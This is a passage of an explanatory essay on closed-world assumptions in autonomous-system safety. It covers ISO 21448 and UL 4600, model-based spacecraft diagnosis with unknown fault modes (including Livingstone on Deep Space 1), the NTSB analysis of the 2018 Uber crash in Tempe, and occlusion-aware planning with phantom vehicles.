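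In one of ISO's examples of a hazard, a car cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is not in its specification. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarizes the standard's requirements for hazardous scenarios. Developers should modify the vehicle until the known ones are acceptably unlikely to cause hazardous behaviour. For the unknown ones, they must show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets criteria set earlier in the process.

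Developers can look for unknown scenarios by varying the conditions of known ones. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) includes reduced friction among the conditions a tester can add to a simulated scenario. Adding it would expose a car with the courier's problem. The paper also concedes that the real world has infinitely many such conditions, too many to cover manually.

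The statistical part of the argument can be made without listing scenarios. If hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate, about 30,000 hours of driving without one give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours. This holds even for hazards nobody could have foreseen, but only if driving conditions during testing resemble those after release. ISO 21448 therefore also requires developers to plan, before release, how they will monitor vehicles on the road. They may have to reassess the risk if they discover a new hazard or if traffic rules or environmental conditions change.

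Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes how ISO 21448 sets acceptance criteria, which the rest of the validation strategy depends on.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles now in its third edition, instead asks for a *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The specified environment has the same role as E, so a safety case is conditional like a proof, though its evidence can include tests and field data.

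The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) contained long lists of prompts for developers to consider. Such lists can alert a team to a hazard that it has missed but another team has met, but they can't include a hazard that nobody has met or imagined. For those hazards, developers need other evidence, such as reports from vehicles in use.

### The case for conditional proofs

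Testing also depends on assumptions about the environment. A courier robot that passes 10,000 tests on dry floors may still be unsafe on wet ones, and the test report may not record that the floors were dry. To prove that the robot is safe, however, the designer has to supply a braking figure, which others can then question.

Dennis and colleagues argue that assumptions can be buried so deeply in a detailed model of the world that even the modellers overlook them. They prefer their own method, which is to prove what they can about the agent alone, then add each assumption about the world as a separate statement. A rescue worker with no training in logic could then read "the person does not move" and object that injured people sometimes crawl.

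In practice, researchers often leave their assumptions vague. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on the control and verification of physical systems. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified and that few papers stated what they assumed about neural networks. They did not count a claim that the environment "behaves reasonably", because no observation could show it false.

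A precise assumption can also be checked while the agent runs. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) turns a robot's listed assumptions into a monitor that identifies which of them do not hold. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) combined a proof with such a monitor for a simulated service robot. The combination kept the robot safe in a wider range of conditions than the original assumptions covered.

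An assumption can cover causes of failure that nobody has listed. The courier's proof assumes braking of at least 1.125 m/s². Water, spilled oil, worn tyres and an overloaded tray could all violate that assumption, and the designer doesn't need to have thought of any of them to state it. A technician could check it on a freshly mopped floor, or the robot could measure its braking at every stop. The robot would then detect the problem the first time it braked on a wet floor, though that would be too late if a bed was 1.0 m ahead.

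## Diagnosing spacecraft faults that nobody listed

Nobody can walk over and inspect a spacecraft, as they could a courier robot that takes too long to stop and cannot work out why. In May 1999, the NASA probe Deep Space 1 was about 96 million km from Earth. Its *telemetry*, the measurements that a craft sends home, took more than five minutes to arrive, and any command in reply took as long again. *Model-based diagnosis* allows a craft to find its own faulty parts by comparing its measurements with a model of its components. How that model describes a broken component largely determines what the craft can do about an unlisted fault.

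### From a failed prediction to a suspect

Struss (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving*, explains the method with a car. Wires 1 and 2 connect the battery to the starter, wires 3 and 4 run on to the rear light, and wires 5 and 6 run on to the headlight. The headlight is on, but the rear light is dark and the starter does nothing. The model covers only correct behaviour: a sound battery supplies voltage, sound wires carry it, and a sound lamp or starter works when it has voltage. Diagnosis then takes four steps:

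1. Assume that every component is sound, and predict what should happen.
2. Compare the predictions with the observations.
3. For each contradiction, record the components that the prediction relied on. At least one of them must be faulty. Such a set is a *conflict*.
4. Find the smallest sets of components that include at least one member of every conflict.

The car produces four conflicts:

| Contradiction | Conflict |
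|---|---|
| The battery should run the starter, which is not working | battery, wires 1–2, starter |
| The battery should light the rear light, which is dark | battery, wires 1–4, rear light |
| The headlight has voltage, so the rear light should too | headlight, wires 5–6, rear light |
| The headlight has voltage, so the starter should too | headlight, wires 3–6, starter |

The rear light and the starter together account for all four, and a mechanic would suspect that pair. But 21 other minimal sets also account for them, including the battery and the headlight.

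Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave the method its standard definition. Let SD be the description of the system, OBS the observations, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ { AB(c) : c ∈ Δ } ∪ { ¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ }

is consistent. Reiter proved that the sets found in step 4 are exactly these diagnoses. He borrowed the predicate AB from McCarthy's work on circumscription, and it does a similar job here. The program treats each component as sound unless the observations force it to do otherwise, which is a closed-world assumption about faults.

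De Kleer and Williams built the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) on the same principle and tested it on digital circuits (*Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, 1987). Neither GDE nor Reiter's theory needs a list of the ways parts can fail. If a lamp breaks in a way that nobody has seen before, the program can still identify the lamp as faulty, because it needs only a description of how a working lamp behaves.

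The drawback is that "abnormal" places no limit on what a component might do. If the battery and the headlight are faulty, the headlight must be shining because it is broken. GDE treats a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to become permanently lit, even with its wires disconnected.

### Listing the ways a part can fail

Engineers usually know how their components tend to break, and a program with this knowledge can narrow the search for a fault. De Kleer and Williams (1989), in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, illustrated this with three inverters in a row, A, B and C. Each inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so an input of 0 should give an output of 1, but the measured output is 0. A model of correct behaviour alone makes all three equally suspect.

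Now suppose that A and B each have a 0.8 per cent chance of sticking at 1 and a 0.1 per cent chance of sticking at 0, and that these figures are reversed for C. The likely explanations are that B is stuck at 1 or that C is stuck at 0, each with a probability of about 43 per cent. The next measurement should therefore be between B and C.

Struss and Dressler (1989), in *"Physical Negation"*, added such *fault modes* to GDE. Their extended program, GDE+, also checks whether a suspect's being faulty would really explain the observations. It relies on a rule for each component:

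¬ok(c) → fault₁(c) ∨ fault₂(c) ∨ … ∨ faultₙ(c)

If the observations exclude every fault on the list, the program concludes that the component is working. In the car example, one rule is that a broken lamp is never lit, so the lit headlight must be working. Once every component has fault modes of this kind, the only diagnosis left is that the rear light and the starter are both broken.

The rule is a different sort of closed-world assumption, one that treats the list of fault modes as complete. Struss describes how it can lead a program to treat a faulty component as working. Suppose wires 1 and 5 are both broken, but the loose end of wire 5 touches a live part and powers the headlight. If the model states that a broken wire carries no voltage, the program rules out the true diagnosis. Reiter had suggested a weaker form of the rule, "normally, a faulty resistor is either open or shorted",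 which allows for unusual faults that are neither.

Friedrich, Gottlob and Nejdl (1990), in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, proposed that engineers list what cannot happen instead of modelling faults. For example, a lamp without voltage is never lit, whether it is sound or broken. The shining headlight must therefore have voltage, which sound wires would carry to the rear light. The program can then reject the diagnosis that only the battery and the headlight are broken. This rule alone reduces the car's 22 candidates to 17. Wires 1 and 5 remain among them because the rule implies nothing about where a broken wire's loose end might be.

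Friedrich and colleagues showed that, for models made of Horn clauses, a program using impossibility rules can find a first diagnosis in polynomial time, while one using fault modes can require exponential time. Impossibility rules also seem safer against unforeseen faults, since the relevant laws of physics are better known than all the ways a part can break. But the rules do not identify which of the 17 candidates is most likely, and a spacecraft that has to act needs that information.

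### A mode that predicts nothing

De Kleer and Williams kept the fault modes and added one more to every component, an *unknown mode* that has a prior probability but makes no predictions, so no observation can contradict it. Their program, Sherlock, ranks diagnoses by probability, so it normally ranks a listed fault above the unknown mode, except when the listed faults fit the observations badly.

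Suppose that a propellant valve has the four modes below and that a sensor reports no flow, half flow or full flow. The craft commands the valve to open. A working valve and a valve stuck open both give full flow, while a valve stuck closed gives none. For a mode with no predicted reading, Sherlock assigns each of the three possible readings a probability of 1/3.

| Mode | Before the reading | After "no flow" | After "half flow" |
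|---|---|---|---|
| ok | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |
| stuck open | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| stuck closed | 0.5% | 93.75% | 0 |
| unknown | 0.1% | 6.25% | 100% |

The third column comes from Bayes' rule. "Stuck closed" has a weight of 0.005 × 1 = 0.005, and "unknown" has 0.001 × 1/3 ≈ 0.00033, which is one-sixteenth of the total. Half flow contradicts every listed mode, so only the unknown mode remains. The program can then identify the valve as the faulty part but can't determine what is wrong with it.

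If the engineers leave out the unknown mode, half flow contradicts every valve state in the model. Reiter proved that a diagnosis exists only if the model is consistent with the observations, so the program finds none. De Kleer and Williams report that early diagnosis programs faced with an unforeseen fault either gave up or started taking useless measurements.

A larger model can produce a wrong answer instead. Suppose the model also includes the flow sensor, which has a 0.2 per cent chance of being broken and, when broken, gives each reading equally often. Without an unknown mode for the valve, a broken sensor is the only explanation for half flow, so the program reports that the sensor is certainly broken and the valve is 99 per cent likely to be sound. A craft acting on this diagnosis could ignore the sensor and fire its engine with half the propellant it needs. With the unknown mode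 restored, the program gives a 67 per cent probability that the sensor is broken and 33 per cent that the valve is at fault, which is enough doubt to justify checking the pressure downstream before the engine fires.

### Objections to the unknown mode

Struss had argued against both probabilities and the unknown mode in the 1980s. His later chapter explains that GDE+ clears a component by excluding all its faults, but no observation can exclude the unknown mode, because it predicts nothing. If every component has an unknown mode, the program can never clear any of them, and it must again consider that the headlight might be faulty. The program therefore has to rank its diagnoses, either by probability, as Sherlock does, or by a fixed order of preference in which the unknown mode comes last. With the fixed order, the program would diagnose "no flow" as "stuck closed", and would consider the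 unknown mode only if no listed fault fitted.

Ranking causes a different problem when an unlisted fault looks like a listed one. Suppose propellant has frozen in the pipe next to the valve. The sensor reports no flow, and Sherlock's diagnosis is that the valve is stuck closed. If the craft cycles the valve and gets the same reading, the weight of the unknown mode falls by another factor of three, and its probability drops from 6 per cent to 2 per cent. Each repeat of the test makes the wrong diagnosis more certain. The same thing happened with De Kleer and Williams's inverters, where a second measurement that excluded nothing reduced the probability of each inverter's unknown mode from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent.

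The 1/3 is somewhat arbitrary, like the courier's figures for "something else", and de Kleer and Williams concede that the assumption behind it is sometimes invalid. If the sensor distinguished 100 levels of flow instead of three, the unknown mode's share after a "no flow" reading would fall from 6 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

A diagnosis program that limits its search may never consider the unknown mode. Twenty components with two modes each have about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations, and with four modes each they have about a trillion. Sherlock therefore examines the most probable diagnoses first. With its usual settings, it can stop once the diagnoses it has found account for 75 per cent of the probability. After an observation of "no flow", "stuck closed" alone accounts for 94 per cent, so the search could end before it reached the unknown mode.

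### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed Livingstone, a spacecraft diagnosis program that uses many of the same ideas. It flew on Deep Space 1 as part of the Remote Agent, an experimental control system in which a planner made plans and an *executive* carried them out. Livingstone monitored the craft's components and proposed ways to recover from faults.

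As Struss describes it, a Livingstone model gives each component a set of normal and fault modes and the possible transitions between them. A valve's normal modes are open and closed, and its fault modes are stuck open and stuck closed. According to the University of Washington lecture notes *Mode identification via Consistency-based diagnosis*, after a command the program must decide whether each component is in the normal mode last commanded or in one of its fault modes. If the commanded modes fit the telemetry, Livingstone reports no fault. Otherwise it searches for combinations of faults that do fit, beginning with the most probable.

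*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) lists diagnosis and recovery among the experiment's aims, along with pursuing goals without detailed commands and replanning after failures from which the craft could not recover. The trials could show that Livingstone recognised failures in a real craft's telemetry, but because the engineers chose which faults to inject, they were a poor test of how it would handle a failure that the team had not thought of.

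During the experiment, the Remote Agent ran into a fault that nobody had listed. In less than 24 hours of operation, it stopped because of a *deadlock*, in which parts of a program wait for something that will never happen. The cause was a concurrency error in the executive, a kind of error that depends on timing. For example, one task may check for a message, find none and go to sleep until a signal wakes it. If another task sends the signal between the check and the sleep, the first task misses it and never wakes up.

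A model of valves, switches and sensors has no mode for a fault that can occur while every component is exactly where the last command put it. The telemetry then fits the diagnosis "no fault". Adding an "unknown" mode wouldn't help, because the program tries that mode only when a prediction fails, and then attributes the failure to a piece of hardware.

Other NASA researchers had already found an error of the same form. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues analysed part of the executive early in development, using the model checker SPIN. They first had to translate the program by hand from LISP into a language SPIN could read, simplifying it on the way. They found five concurrency errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have revealed them. One of the errors exposed a major design flaw.

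The error that stopped the Remote Agent in space was, in Havelund and colleagues' words, "exactly isomorphic" to one of those five, but it was in a part of the software that they had not analysed. After the deadlock, a team working under clean-room conditions found it again with Java PathFinder, the model checker that AJPF extends. The earlier proof-based work missed the error because nobody had checked that code, not because of a wrong assumption about space. Fault injection had not exposed the error either.

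### Livingstone 2

NASA later uploaded a successor, Livingstone 2, to the Earth-observing satellite EO-1, where it monitored the satellite's normal operation under an on-board planner and demonstrated that it could diagnose failures. Livingstone 2 can track several possible faults over time, which helps when later evidence contradicts an earlier diagnosis. If a valve gives no flow on the first command and half flow on the second, "stuck closed" was probably wrong from the start. A program that kept other explanations after the first reading can move to the next one, instead of starting again as it would if it had kept only the best.

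Researchers also built an automatic tester for Livingstone. It simulates sequences of commands and faults, backtracks to try alternatives, and reports any case where Livingstone's diagnosis differs from the simulated fault. The simulator can use the same model as Livingstone. When it does, the tests take little work to prepare and are good at exposing mistakes in the search, but they cannot reveal a fault mode missing from the model, because the simulator lacks it too.

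### Causes that are not components

An unknown mode allows a listed component to behave in an unlisted way, but it doesn't cover causes that aren't components, such as ice in a pipe. Struss counts this among the main limits of the method, because a malfunction often comes from an unexpected object or substance, or from a connection that should not exist.

His example is a waterworks whose drinking water suddenly contained too much iron. The operators knew of no source, but the reservoir's sediment contained solid iron, which had dissolved when the water at the bottom turned acidic, probably because of an algal bloom. No pump or filter had broken, so a program that could diagnose faults only in the plant's components would have had to misdiagnose a working one. In the terms used earlier, the iron was novelty outside the vocabulary, and adding a catch-all mode to each pump would not supply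 the missing symbol.

Collins (1994) tried to explain unanticipated failures with a general theory of physical processes instead of a list of faults. If such a theory covered freezing, a program could infer ice from a cold pipe with no flow, even though nobody had listed ice as a fault of that pipe. The method can diagnose many unlisted faults, since one law of freezing applies to every pipe on the craft, but somebody must still have included freezing in the theory.

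A cruder approach is to give a vaguer diagnosis. Abbott (1988) built Draphys, a program for diagnosing aircraft subsystems, which uses specific knowledge of faults where it can and falls back on a more abstract hypothesis when a fault is new. An abstract diagnosis of the frozen pipe might be "something is restricting the flow in this line", which doesn't identify the ice. Unlike the unknown mode, though, it would let the craft predict that opening the valve further will not restore full flow, so the craft could choose a different line.

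### Recovery and safe mode

To recover, a craft must find a configuration that achieves its goals despite the fault. Struss writes the requirement as

STATE ∪ MODEL ⊨ GOALS

where STATE is the new configuration and MODEL describes the faulty system. Williams (2010) adds that the program should choose the cheapest set of modes that it can command and that guarantees the goal. A listed fault makes this fairly easy. Suppose that two valves, A and B, supply an engine through parallel pipes, and that either can provide the full flow alone. If A is stuck closed, it passes nothing, so opening B gives exactly the right flow.

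If A is in its unknown mode, it may let through anything from nothing to the full flow. Opening B then gives the engine between one and two times the propellant it should have, so recovery can't be proved. Struss also describes a weaker test, which requires only that the new configuration be consistent with the goals. Opening B passes because A might be letting nothing through. But an unknown mode is consistent with almost any goal, so the test offers little protection. The craft can guarantee the right flow only if it can make A irrelevant. With an extra shut-off valve in A's pipe, it could close off that branch and use B.

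Few parts of a spacecraft have both a spare and a means of isolating the original, so the usual response to an unknown fault is *safe mode*. The craft stops its scientific work and any manoeuvre that can wait, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps itself warm and listens for instructions from Earth. These goals are easier than the original ones and depend on fewer components. An engine valve in an unknown mode threatens a course correction, but it matters much less once the craft has shut off its propellant and is drifting between planets. Waiting usually delays the mission's work by hours or days, but it gives engineers time to study the telemetry and think of causes that the model does not contain.

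Safe mode can fail if it depends on the faulty part. A spacecraft may need its thrusters to turn towards the Sun, and a leaking thruster may spin the craft faster than the others can correct. Designers can reduce this risk by using separate equipment for safe mode, though this adds mass.

At other times, stopping is the danger. Suppose a probe has to slow down by 600 m/s to enter orbit around a planet, and its engine slows it by 0.25 m/s² at full flow. The burn takes 600/0.25 = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes. If an unknown fault halves the flow and the thrust from the start, the burn takes 80 minutes. It may fail, because the probe will spend part of that time too far from the planet for the braking to have its full effect, and because the flow may not stay at half. But if the probe shuts down its engine and asks for help, it will fly past the planet. At the distance of Deep Space 1, the reply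 would take more than a quarter of the planned burn to arrive, even if the engineers knew the answer at once. The engineers therefore have to decide before the burn begins whether the probe should keep firing through a fault it cannot identify.

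## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

The designers of a self-driving car also have to decide in advance what it should do in an emergency. In 2018, the software in Uber's test cars delayed hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 m away.

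The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). It was driving itself in the right-hand lane with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, on board. The road was dry and had working street lights. Herzberg was crossing from the median towards the right-hand side of the road, where there was no crosswalk.

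### The last six seconds

The table follows the NTSB's timeline. From 5.2 seconds before impact, every classification came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (radar) | no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the car |
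| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
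| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane; the delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | the operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed a little before the impact, but mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The data do not show whether the slowdown planned in the last 0.2 seconds had begun.

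### How the software lost her movement

To predict where an object would go, the software combined a *goal*, which depended on the object's class and position, with a *tracking history*, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical attachment to the main report, describes the rules:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually had the goal of travelling along that lane.
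- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.
- An object classed as "other" had no goal either. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

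Herzberg was about 3 m from the median when the radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane, about 6 m from the median. She had walked 3 m in 1.7 seconds, roughly 1.75 m/s, straight towards the car's lane.

The software's predictions did not reflect the pedestrian's movement. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with only one recorded position. It could not calculate a speed from one position, so it predicted that she would stay still. When a classification lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software began a new history of positions, but it then predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but it dropped this plan 0.3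 seconds later.

The software's rules allowed it to predict that someone would cross without a crosswalk, but only from the observed movement of a steadily classified pedestrian. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the changes of class removed the record of her movement. The NTSB attachment attributes both the wrong classes and the wrong paths to the missing crosswalk, which partly supports the view that the software had no concept of a jaywalker.

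### Which assumptions were closed

Most of these rules correspond to one of the closures described at the start, though the most damaging one does not.

| Design choice | Assumption |
|---|---|
| An object with no tracking history is stationary | closure of facts |
| Traffic follows its lane, and pedestrians have no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | closure of events |
| Every object is a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" | closure of vocabulary |
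| An object whose class changes is a new object | unique names |
| The software delays hard braking by one second, and does not brake hard just to soften a crash | none |
| Volvo's own emergency braking is off | none |
| One operator supervises the car | none |

Treating an unknown speed as zero is the same mistake as treating an unchecked corridor as clear. The software also assumed a closed set of events, since it gave no class of object the goal of crossing the road where Herzberg crossed it.

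Uber's object categories are a less clear case, because they included pedestrians and a catch-all, "other." But the software predicted that any object classed as "other" would stay where it was, whereas the unknown mode in de Kleer and Williams's diagnosis program predicts nothing. A catch-all helps little if the program assumes that everything in it is harmless.

The software added new objects to its model as the sensors detected them, so the closure of objects did not fail. If anything, the software added too many, because it treated the woman as a new object each time her classification changed. Treating her this way resembles Reiter's unique-names assumption, and it erased the evidence that she was crossing.

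The last three rows of the table do not involve a closed-world assumption. Uber introduced the delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. If the danger remained after one second and the permitted braking could still prevent the crash, the car braked. If the permitted braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

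Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. When it began, the car was about 22 m from her. Under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, the brakes would have needed more than a second to build up to 7 m/s², and a rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph. With Uber's later limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which is much less likely to kill.

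Volvo's factory system might have prevented the crash. It could detect pedestrians and bicyclists and brake by itself, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies gave two reasons: their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system if both sent commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, in which the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

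### If the car had kept her track

Suppose the software had kept Herzberg's track through every change of class and had assumed, whatever the class, that she would continue to move as before. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had been detecting her for a second, and she was about 5.5 m from the median. When the car reached her, she would be

5.5 + 1.75 × 4.2 ≈ 12.9 m

from the median. The car's lane ran from about 10.2 to 14.3 m, so the software would have predicted a collision while the car was still some 80 m away.

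Even under Uber's original limits on braking, the car needed only about 42 m to stop from that speed. It could have started braking as late as about 2.2 seconds before impact without this counting as an emergency, so the one-second delay would not have applied. On these figures, the software would have had two seconds to confirm the prediction and still avoid her.

Both rule changes in this counterfactual matter. If the software had kept the history but still treated every "other" object as stationary, the history would have made no difference while she was in that class. The goals might also have outweighed the history. At 3.9 seconds, the software had tracked her as a vehicle for 0.3 seconds, during which she moved half a metre sideways, and it still predicted that she would follow the lane. The full 1.3 seconds of lidar history, with over 2 metres of sideways movement, would have been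 harder to reconcile with that prediction, but the published rules are too general to establish whether the prediction would have changed.

Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. The company reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. But the new version differed in several ways, including that it could predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping her tracking history.

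People often walk towards a road and stop at the kerb, so a car that predicted from movement alone and assumed they would all keep going would brake far too often. Uber had added the one-second delay because of false alarms, and a more open model could well have produced more of them.

### The operator, the company and the model

The NTSB determined instead that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The evidence for this is strong. The phone was streaming a television show, and while the car was moving she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators log unusual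 events, but its records contain no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green agrees with the Board that repeated uneventful trips wear down a driver's vigilance, so he finds it inexplicable that it then named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as a mere contributor. His argument is a good explanation of why an operator's attention drifts, but watching a television show goes well beyond drifting.

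The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the self-driving division had a technical team for system safety, but no formal safety plan, operational safety division or safety manager. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

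Unlike the operator's phone use, the closed-world reading explains why a car with working sensors did nothing to avoid a collision for more than four seconds after detecting somebody. But it covers only the software, and Uber itself already knew about jaywalkers, the possibility that the software left out. The company trained its operators to deal with them, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians on a short stretch of the road around the crash site, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

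Although Herzberg's crossing was novel to the model, it was therefore a familiar kind of event to the people who had built and supervised it. The NTSB treated it as an anticipated risk that Uber had failed to manage, which seems the better description of the company's mistake. A developer can put a car with a known gap in its model on the road if something else reliably compensates for it. Uber relied on a single operator, whom it seldom checked, and switched off the other system that might have braked.

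### After the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then, the software kept an object's previous positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed the one-second delay, and the car now braked hard even when that could only reduce the severity of a crash. The company had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It had put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. That is encouraging, but a car at 25 mph can start braking later than one at 45 mph because it needs far less distance to stop.

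Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Streetsblog USA (2019) reported. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division.

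Later robotaxis have also failed in situations that their designers knew about. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because cars would slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Talk1370 reported a further violation in Austin the following March. The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 is a better example of an event that designers had not fully provided for. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they could ask the company for confirmation first. This arrangement depended on few cars asking at once, and Smart Cities Dive reported Waymo's explanation that the requests overwhelmed its capacity to respond. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across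 Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the company's statement that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, with at least 63 retrieved manually, although Fortune (2025) gave the size of Waymo's fleet in the city only as "hundreds".

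## Planning for road users the car cannot see

Uber's sensors had Elaine Herzberg in view for more than five seconds. Other crashes involve people and vehicles that no sensor on the car could have detected in time. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions that Waymo reported between October 2023 and April 2024. In the first, a city bus hid a passenger car; in the second, a delivery truck hid a cyclist; and in the third, an SUV hid a car turning left. The collisions caused only minor injuries, and the reports assign no blame.

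The planners described here treat any area the car cannot see as if it might contain any road user their assumptions allow, and they accept only plans that would be safe if it did. A planner that reacts only to detected objects treats the same area as empty.

### Phantoms at the edge of view

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, described a planner that repeats five steps ten times a second:

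1. It computes the region that the car's sensors can see.
2. It finds each place where the edge of that region crosses a lane from which a vehicle could reach the car's route.
3. It puts an imaginary vehicle on each of those edges. The vehicle may be anywhere along the edge, at any speed from zero to 10 per cent above the limit.
4. It computes every position that the imaginary vehicle could reach over the next few seconds.
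5. It takes a candidate plan, which consists of a tenth of a second of normal driving followed by a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, usually a stop. It accepts the plan only if the car never overlaps any of the positions from step 4.

Later researchers call the imaginary vehicle a *phantom*. It gives the car a reason to slow down, whereas the similar placeholder for an injured person in the rescue robot's planner gave the robot a reason to enter a room.

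Step 4 uses two limits. A vehicle that starts at position s with velocity v, and can accelerate by at most a in any direction, must be inside a circle with centre s + vt and radius ½at² after t seconds. Orzechowski and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², so the radius is 5 m after one second. Their program encloses the circles for all the phantom's possible starting positions, speeds and headings in one polygon. It also calculates how far a vehicle could travel along its lane without exceeding its top speed. A vehicle is subject to both limits, so the program keeps only the area where the two results overlap. This area may include positions that no vehicle could reach, which makes the car more cautious than necessary, but it includes every position that the assumptions allow.

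The proof of safety is by induction. The car starts with a manoeuvre it has already checked. If a new plan passes the test, the car drives the first tenth of a second of it and then has a newly checked manoeuvre available. If no plan passes, the car carries out the manoeuvre it checked in the previous cycle.

A car that stops halfway across a busy lane may be in more danger than one that keeps moving, so before the car enters such a lane, the planner has to verify that it can clear the lane or merge with a safe gap.

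### The speed a parked van allows

A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs

10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 6) ≈ 13.3 m

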